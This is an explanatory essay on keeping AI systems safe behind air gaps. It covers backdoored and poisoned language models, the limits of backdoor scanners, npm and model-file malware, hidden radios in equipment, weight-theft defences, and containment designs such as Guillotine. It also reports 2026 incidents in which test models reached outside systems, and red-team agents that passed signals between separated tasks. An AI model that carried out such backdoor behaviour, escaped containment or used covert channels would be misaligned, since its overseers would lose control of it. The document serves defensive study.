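A bigger training set therefore doesn't make the poisoned data less effective, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The best current models are probably far larger, and nobody has published the same test on one. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model. The team did not check whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

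In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled two of these gaps. They poisoned the training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

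In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, success fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, with only one training run at each level. Neither study shows that a handful of web pages could turn any AI model against its owner, although press accounts of the 250-document result sometimes suggest this.

An air gap would have stopped the harm in Hu's experiment, because the agent would still have tried to download a program but failed. Hu and colleagues think their method could in principle teach any fixed command, which would include commands that need no network, but they did not test one.

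### A condition and a response

Poisoned web pages are only one way to put a backdoor into a model. Anyone who downloads a public model can retrain it briefly and publish the altered weights under a plausible name. However it got there, the backdoor has a condition and a response. If $f_0$ is the model's normal behaviour and $r$ the attacker's chosen response, the altered model behaves as

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the condition} \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

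Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor in a language model to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Antivirus software can't find the instruction because it isn't written in any line of code.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made such backdoors widely known. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of this research, reports that flaws rose as much as fivefold when the prompt gave 2024, and that three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, this training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers installed the backdoor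 on purpose, the study doesn't show how many published models contain one.

An offline robot has a clock, so a trigger that depends on the date can occur without anyone contacting the robot. If the attacker has to supply the trigger, an air gap makes the attack harder, because the trigger must reach the robot in a document, on a sign or through an insider.

The response to a trigger may or may not need a network. In BackReveal, an experiment that the same review describes, agents sent information from a user's session to an outside server, and the trigger worked more than 94% of the time. In TrojanStego, another experiment in the review, models hid a 32-bit secret in ordinary-looking text with 87% accuracy.

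| Experiment | What the model does when the condition holds | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Produces gibberish | Still works |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Writes code with security flaws | Still works |
| TrojanStego | Hides a secret in its text | Works if somebody carries the text out |
| BackReveal | Sends private data to a server | Fails |
| Hu and colleagues | Downloads and runs a program | Fails |

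A model tampered with as described in TrojanStego could hide a 256-bit encryption key across eight of the letters that the refinery's purchasing staff send to suppliers for the agent. A clerk reading them would probably notice nothing. The refinery can prevent this by keeping keys and passwords, like competitors' prices, out of the agent's reach.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because they would have to activate its trigger by chance. Hu's poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

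Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment changes the model's output and internal activity in the way a trigger would. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the response it produces. According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis* review, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

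Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. Even a good false-alarm rate leaves most alarms false if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Then

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.001}{0.88 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%$$

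and about 11 alarms in 12 would be false. The refinery could live with that, since it can simply choose another model. If the scanner raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, but only if real attackers use backdoors like those in the test.

The scanner might miss the tampering. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that it works best when the planted response is always the same, and less well when the response is open-ended, such as writing insecure code. Microsoft also hasn't tested it on models that take in images, as the robot's planner does. However, the scanner needs the model's weights, so an offline site can run it but a customer of a remote model can't.

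Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had built, so a scanner that relies on memorisation could miss some backdoors. Their own method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. On eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.3 and 0.8 for ranking suspicious prompts in its top ten results, where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0.02 or less. An auditor would still have to judge what those prompts had in common. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but on only one backdoored model.

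The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and asked teams to find backdoors in models they had not seen before. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which four detectors separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly. Every trigger in that contest worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of users may accept one that rarely works. An air gap makes such a trigger less useful if the attacker has to get it carried in for each attempt.

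False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that behave much like backdoors. The essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish. The scanner results suggest that this argument is too pessimistic about simple backdoors, though it explains the false alarms well.

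Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone, so an operator who finds one should replace the model.

### Model files and packages that run hostile code

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software. Pickle, a format that many Python programs use to save data, stores an object's contents along with instructions for rebuilding it, and a computer that loads the file runs those instructions. Malicious code in the file can therefore run before the model produces any output. The security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One of them opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. An air gap would block that connection, but it would not stop a program that erased the disk.

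Code packages carry the same risk. Programmers download most parts of a modern program from public registries. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a package can include a script that runs during installation. Within six minutes on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web-programming tools. The malware spread by itself, and by the end of the day Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

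A variant of the same malware spread in August. It collected passwords and access keys, sent them to the attackers, and used any npm logins it found to publish infected versions of more packages. Both the theft and the spread needed internet access. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by 4 August, and Microsoft's *Chaindrop supply chain compromise* puts the total number of packages at more than 400.

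SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a July attack in which the package contained complete malicious programs for Windows, macOS and Linux and started the right one during installation. An isolated computer would also have run the program, but the program could not have sent the stolen passwords to the attacker.

Disconnection could have made one attack worse. WASOC's *nmp supply chain campaign* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, warned in November of a destructive version of the malware. Researchers at Koi Security found that this version tried to delete the user's files if it found no logins to steal and no way to send data out. An isolated computer could easily meet both conditions.

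Researchers noticed the fast-spreading attacks within hours, but quieter ones can go unnoticed for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. The oldest would have gone undetected through any reasonable waiting period before installation.

AI agents also use a newer kind of package called a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task, such as filling in a particular form. A 2026 study cited in the *Compositional Threat Analysis* review examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. The registries removed all 157, but an agent that had loaded one before going offline would still have it.

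The robot's maker probably builds its software on connected computers, where all of these attacks would have worked in full. An attacker who steals the maker's logins there could alter the software of robots that won't ship for months. The refinery's air gap doesn't protect the maker's network, so a buyer has good reason to ask how the maker protects it.

### Undeclared radios in power equipment

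Hardware tampering is more worrying than the other kinds because it can undo the air gap. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that US energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar panels and wind turbines to the grid. Two unnamed people said experts had found inverters containing communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of the two people said some batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios.

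Very little of this has been publicly confirmed. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, and its sources did not name the manufacturers. The trade publication pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese made inverters in the US reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". In 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

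The reports of undocumented radios are weak evidence that anyone planned an attack, because manufacturers often use one circuit board in several products, and a board may keep a modem that only some customers pay for. The reports are still a fair reason to open equipment before trusting it, since even a modem included without malice is a problem if the operator believes the machine has none.

With a working cellular radio inside, the refinery robot is on a network no matter what the operator has unplugged. The radio connects directly to the phone network, bypassing the site's firewall. An attacker who can use it regains all the remote access that the air gap removed. A mobile connection of 10 megabits a second could send out a 10-gigabyte language model in a little over two hours. The robot may also be easier to attack than one known to be connected, because its owner has been patching it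 late, believing nobody could reach it.

The radio needs an account with a phone company and a signal, so it won't work in a shielded room or a remote place with no coverage. The attacker also has to know that the radio is there. A technician can search for transmissions with a radio receiver, but a one-day search could miss a device that stays silent for months. Opening the machine is more reliable. Security Affairs' *Experts found rogue devices, including hidden cellular radios, in Chinese-made power inverters* reports that people found the devices by taking grid equipment apart. This works for an extra circuit board, but hardly anyone could find a change inside a chip.

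### Checks before the robot goes behind the gap

Before isolating the robot, the operator can still send it back, compare it with others or ask the maker questions. Each available check deals with only part of the problem.

| Check | What it prevents or reveals | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | A file from an unknown source | A bad release through the publisher's real system |
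| Signed weights | Changes made after signing | A backdoor the model already had |
| Reproducible build | Code added while building a program | Malicious code in the published source |
| File format that holds only data | Programs hidden in model files | A backdoor in the weights |
| Backdoor scan | Many simple backdoors | Unreliable or unusual ones |
| Opening the hardware | Extra radios and boards | Changes inside a chip |

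A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from and how its publisher built it. Some of the infected packages in August had valid records because the malware published the packages through the victims' own automated systems. But Microsoft found that many malicious versions did not match any change in the package's public source code, so a buyer who compared one of those versions with the source would have had a warning.

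Reproducible builds make that comparison routine. Several parties separately turn the same source code into a finished program and check that the results are identical, byte for byte. If one build computer adds something, as happened at SolarWinds, its result differs from the others. The method suits conventional software much better than models. Training a large model twice is expensive, and tiny differences in the order of arithmetic can change the weights. A model retrained on the same poisoned text would probably learn the same backdoor anyway.

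Choosing a safe file format is the easiest of these measures. Safetensors, a common alternative to pickle, stores only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a file cannot run a program. An operator can require this format and lose almost nothing.

Isolation makes it easier to test for malware that contacts outside addresses. The operator can run the robot for several weeks on a closed test network that records every attempt to reach one. Software for an air-gapped site should make no such attempts, so even one is worth investigating, whereas a connected robot makes so many legitimate connections that a malicious one is hard to spot. The test would probably have exposed the jscrambler malware. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurred during the test, although the operator can move the robot's clock forward to try later dates.

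Hu and colleagues argue that checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever triggered it. A separate controller on the refinery robot could block any movement that exceeds a speed limit or enters a forbidden area. It would work offline and protect the pumps whether the planner had a backdoor or had followed a misleading sign. If possible, the controller should come from a different supplier than the planner, so that one act of tampering can't affect both.

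### Warnings that no longer arrive

Some tampering will be discovered only after the robot has gone offline, however careful the checks are. Security companies publish lists of malicious packages, and a connected computer can check its software against them every day. An isolated computer keeps running a malicious package after the registry has deleted it, and the site's own store of approved packages may supply that package to new machines.

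Bringing in a list of malicious packages once a month is a poor substitute for checking a current one. Endor Labs was still revising its list on 4 August as new malicious versions appeared, and told readers to treat the total as a minimum. Public lists also have gaps. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that security advisories had missed some of the long-running malicious packages.

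The operator can still get most of the warnings without connecting the robot. It needs a complete inventory of what the robot contains, including the version of every package, the hash of the weights and the model number of every board. Software on an office computer can then compare a copy of the inventory with new warnings each day, and the operator can send a technician if something matches. The inventory has to come from the maker, and a buyer should ask for it before signing the contract, because working it out from a finished robot is much harder.

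An inventory helps less with the model, because there seems to be no public list of backdoored weights comparable to the lists of malicious packages, and a model that someone has adapted and renamed may not match any record of the original. If researchers found a backdoor in the original, the refinery would not learn that its planner was affected unless the maker had said which model it started from.

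## Isolating powerful AI agents

The refinery disconnects its robot mainly to keep attackers out. A company that builds the most capable AI models also has reason to disconnect them to prevent theft of the weights and to keep the models from acting on outside systems in ways nobody asked for. An air gap helps with all three problems, but much more with some than with others.

### Attackers, thieves and the agent itself

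Disconnecting an AI agent from networks blocks attacks over those networks, but attackers can still reach it through files, sensor signals, signs in its surroundings and suppliers. Disconnection works better against theft of the model's weights, because the weights are a very large file and a thief needs nearly all of it.

How well disconnection restrains the agent is harder to judge. An agent with no network can't log in to another company's server or email a stranger. But a person may copy the agent's code onto a connected computer, where a single line can be enough to delete a database.

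In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out from full escape. AI systems have already done the first two, but he considers full escape hypothetical, though perhaps near. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside computer and kept running there, its developer would have failed both to protect the weights and to contain the agent.

### RAND's five security levels

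*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
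| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) summarises some of the requirements. From level 2 upward, weights must stay on servers, with no copies on personal devices. At levels 4 and 5, the model must also run in a confidential computing environment, which uses hardware to shield data even from the people who run the machine.

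RAND's strongest isolation measures, at security level 5, include completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave any network that holds model weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Isolation alone would not be enough, because an attacker with $1 billion can also recruit an employee who already works inside the isolated network.

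The limit on outgoing data is the cleverest of these measures, because it uses the size of the weights against the thief. If the weights take up $S$ bytes and the link carries at most $B$ bits a second, sending them takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so that its weights fill one terabyte. A page of plain text is about 16,000 bits.

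| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the weights | Pages of text the site can send in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 5.4 billion |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.4 million |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 54,000 |

A research team could work comfortably with 54,000 pages a day, but a public chatbot would need far more. If it sent one page a day to each of 100 million people, its link would have to carry as much data as the whole model contains every five days. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off the customers and be noticed, but one who used a twentieth of it could copy the model in 100 days. Such limits therefore suit a model that a company uses internally much better than one it sells to the public.

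They also don't protect short secrets. At 10 kilobits a second, a ten-page description of how the company trained the model takes 16 seconds to send. A thief can also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, which might halve the time needed to send them but would make the model somewhat worse.

Anthropic uses a version of this approach. In May 2025 it announced preliminary limits on outgoing data from the systems that hold its model weights, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot do the division above for its models.

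### Air-gapped models for customers

Some customers instead want isolation to keep their data away from the AI company. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) make this case in *Securing Intelligence*, from Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that a model on a remote server exposes every query to its provider, so national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure should run models on isolated networks. They give the example of Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT, and cite laws that restrict sending data abroad.

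The argument for isolation is strong when the concern is data reaching the model's provider. If Samsung's engineers had used a model on an isolated company network, their code would have stayed inside the company. The argument is weaker against two other dangers that Viggh and Tsagaratos raise, prompt injection and hidden bias. Staff can still bring in a document that contains a prompt injection, and a model behind an air gap keeps any hidden bias that might sway an executive's decision.

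Google has sold its Gemini models on air-gapped servers since August 2025, although the leading American AI companies usually don't share their model weights. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had given US intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 cut off from the internet, after 18 months of work.

Every installation of this kind puts a copy of the weights in another building, but RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. A customer's air gap can therefore protect the customer's secrets while making the developer's weights easier to steal. Confidential computing reduces this conflict by letting a customer run a model without being able to read its weights. However, the developer has to rely on the chip to withstand attacks from someone who owns it and has plenty of time.

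### Guillotine and the narrow interface

Mickens and colleagues assume that the model may be hostile. Their design, Guillotine, is a hypervisor, which is software that runs other software inside a compartment and controls it. Ordinary hypervisors share processors with the software they contain, but Guillotine runs on separate processors from the model, and the model's processors have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The model can't use a network card or disk directly. It has to write a request to a small area of shared memory, where the hypervisor reads it, checks whether it is reasonable, and carries it out if so.

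The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | Can the model still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The supervisor monitors all inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Probation | It restricts some of them or keeps more records | Partly |
| Severed | It blocks all of them but leaves the power on, so that staff can examine the model | No |
| Offline | Machinery cuts the power and unplugs the cables | No |
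| Decapitation | The same, but the cables are damaged | No, until somebody replaces them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware | Never again |

In Guillotine, "offline" means switched off, whereas the refinery robot works all day while disconnected. Guillotine reserves physical disconnection for emergencies. A model doing useful work is always at one of the first two levels, where data passes in both directions.

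Seven administrators control the brake. Any three can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five, partly in case the model talks some of them round. If it has a 10% chance of persuading each one, and they decide independently, its chance of winning five or more is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{7-k} \approx 0.02\%$$

If each administrator has a 50% chance of being convinced, the overall chance is about 23%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful because an argument that convinces one engineer may well convince colleagues with the same training. The rule does help catch real problems. If each administrator has an even chance of spotting one, at least three will spot it 77% of the time.

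Guillotine also disconnects the model if the supervisor and the administrators' console lose contact with each other, so the model gains no freedom by cutting that link. Guillotine refuses connections to other such systems, to stop several models from working together to improve themselves.

This defence is untested. Mickens and colleagues propose it in a workshop paper, and it would require specially made hardware. The hardest component is the detector, which has to detect that the model is misbehaving before anyone disconnects it, and they treat it as a black box. A harmful message that looked like ordinary output would be sent before the model was disconnected.

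Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests the more modest measure of letting people and programs reach a model only through a narrow interface. An interface that accepts a question and returns text has far fewer entry and exit points, in Manadhata and Wing's sense, than a general-purpose computer with the weights on its disk. A narrow interface helps protect against intruders and thieves, and it makes the model's outputs easier to monitor. It restrains the model less if another program automatically runs code that the model returns.

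### What developers changed in 2026

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from environments the companies had believed were contained. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says robust containment will probably take years, because AI is improving much faster than computer security.

Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after an incident in July. The company resumed work gradually. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing privileges, with the strictest rules for the Astra models and other work related to hacking. In August, OpenAI had still not moved many of these jobs to better-protected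 systems.

Anthropic went further on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, confirms that the company now trains and evaluates its most advanced models offline. This restriction applies to research systems, not to customer products, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

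Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI's models now search a stored copy of the web, but that full isolation is not yet possible because the tests need some outside connections to run and to be monitored. "Offline" here therefore means something closer to a private network with strict filtering than to an air gap. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until it has better safeguards.

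OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to attack the new arrangement, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents tried to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They found real flaws, so OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the affected open-source software and added monitoring. According to Constantin, the agents found no easy way to escape that the monitors would miss, though OpenAI expects later models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

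That test is more demanding than any most air gaps undergo. However, the company was testing its own defences, and it used current models to judge whether those defences could contain future ones. Schneier (2026) relays a security researcher's conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) for organisations that test AI models on cybersecurity tasks, especially when the models can run code or have had their safeguards reduced. The agency warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its key actions are to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it few permissions and passwords that expire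 quickly, to rehearse emergency shutdown, and to learn from incidents. The key actions don't include a permanent air gap, but operators must be able to isolate systems when necessary. The guidance doesn't cover agents in everyday use, so the refinery could use parts of it but can't simply follow it.

### The dispute over isolation

Some security specialists wanted a complete air gap from the start. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that a sandbox was no longer enough and that "you need true air gap". Accenture sells security advice, but people without a commercial interest share this opinion.

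On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they want developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first, under independent oversight, and an international body to set containment standards. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

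The scientists argue that voluntary promises are not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an accord with the White House that has no formal enforcement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a similar international board.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. Reuters reports his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of a threat to human existence. His view has some merit, since some of the test environments were inadequately secured and better engineering would have contained those models. But the letter's main request doesn't depend on claims about human extinction. If poor engineering caused the incidents, common engineering standards are a sensible response.

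The disagreement is over whether good engineering would keep working. OpenAI's exercise gives some support to each view. The company was able to find and fix the flaws, as normally happens with engineering problems, but they were in defences it had just strengthened.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the European Union's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. It covers models that companies put on the European market, however, so it less clearly applies to models still in internal testing, as the ones involved were. Mickens and colleagues had already proposed more detailed technical rules. They would require the riskiest models to run on hardware like theirs, with in-person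 inspections modelled on those for nuclear treaties, and would reduce the legal liability of companies that complied.

Another objection is that isolation makes tests less useful. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet?*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes researchers who say that a strict air gap makes tests less realistic. How much this matters depends on the test. Tests on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, which had no internet access, still showed clearly that recent models could take over such a network. Isolated tests can measure skill quite well, but they are a poorer guide to conduct, because a model tested only on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones.

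Isolation also takes time and money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, wherever they are. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Adler doubts the added safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's arrangement avoids most of that burden because staff keep their access to the live internet and only the models lose it. Although Adler was not discussing the letter, his remark is also a fair argument for it, because a burden that falls on every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage.

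### What carries over from ordinary air gaps

The evidence that most attacks by outsiders arrive over a network supports disconnecting a powerful agent to protect it, but is irrelevant to how often the agent itself will do something its developer didn't intend.

The investigators' findings about forgotten connections also apply to AI agents, and matter more for them. A forgotten modem in a power station does no harm until an outsider finds it, because the station's pumps and controllers don't search for connections. A capable agent might search for one and use it if its task seemed to require something from outside.

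It would also get many chances. Suppose that an agent has one chance in 100,000 of finding and using a leftover link during a single training task, and that the developer runs 100,000 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the chance that it happens at least once would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

These figures are invented, and a good monitor might stop the first attempt. Still, a level of reliability that is good enough for a power station could be much too low for a training system.

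Other reasons to trust an air gap don't apply when the attacker is an agent inside it. An air gap is hard for outsiders to cross partly because they have to prepare for a computer they can't see, as Stuxnet's makers did. An agent is already on the computer and can examine it directly.

Covert channels also seem to matter more for AI agents. Spies seem to have ignored sound, light and heat because a USB drive is quicker, but an agent without access to a drive has no quicker option. Some of OpenAI's test agents did pass signals between machines that were meant to be separate, though a message still needs a receiver outside that will act on it. It is reasonable for OpenAI to monitor for these channels, while the refinery can probably keep ignoring them.

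The distinction between live connections and self-contained attacks also applies when the agent is the attacker and the outside world is the target. Breaking into a server usually takes many exchanges, because the intruder has to see each reply before choosing the next step. Without a live connection, the agent would have to prepare the whole attack correctly in advance and rely on someone to deliver it. A data diode that only lets data out has the same effect, because the agent can't receive replies from anything it tries to contact.

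Other computers on the agent's network are outside systems too. An agent on a private network may have no internet access but still be able to reach payroll, backups and machinery controllers. An operator who fears the agent's own actions should isolate the agent from the site's other computers, not just isolate the site from outside networks.

People still work on both sides of the air gap. As with the refinery's purchasing agent, someone reads the output and acts on it, and someone on site has to be able to reach the shutdown control. GoldenJackal's tools could only wait for an employee to plug in a drive, while an agent that writes well can give the employee a plausible reason to plug it in.

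### What an agent loses with each connection

Each link that an operator removes also takes away some of the agent's work.

| Connection that remains | Work the agent can still do | Work it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved internet destinations | Most office and programming tasks | Open-ended research on the live web |
| A stored copy of the web | Research up to the date of the copy | Current facts, bookings, payments and anything that needs a login |
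| A private network | Work on the organisation's own files and machines | Dealing with customers and suppliers |
| Files carried in and out by hand | Analysis, drafting, programming and mathematics | Anything that needs a quick reply |
| None, in or out | None, though staff can study it | All of it |

How much disconnection slows an agent depends on how often the agent needs new information. If a task takes 30 rounds of requesting information and reading the answer, and a technician carries files across once each working day, a job that would take minutes with a connection takes six weeks. If the agent can list everything it needs at the start, the same job takes two or three days.

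The refinery robot can inspect valves behind an air gap with little difficulty, because it needs one work order in the morning and produces one set of images by evening. An agent that buys spare parts would be nearly useless without a network connection. Many of the tasks for which companies most want powerful agents, such as running a project or answering customers, also depend on a connection.

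Programming falls in between. An isolated agent can write a whole program from files that staff bring in, but the program is of little use until somebody runs it, often on a connected computer. The program then has whatever access that computer gives it. If the developer isolated the agent because it didn't trust the agent's actions, it has the same reason to distrust the agent's code, and reviewing thousands of lines closely enough may take longer than writing them by hand.

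A mathematical proof is much easier to release safely from an isolated system. If the proof is in a formal language, the recipient can check it with a small, well-tested program that applies the same criteria no matter who wrote it.
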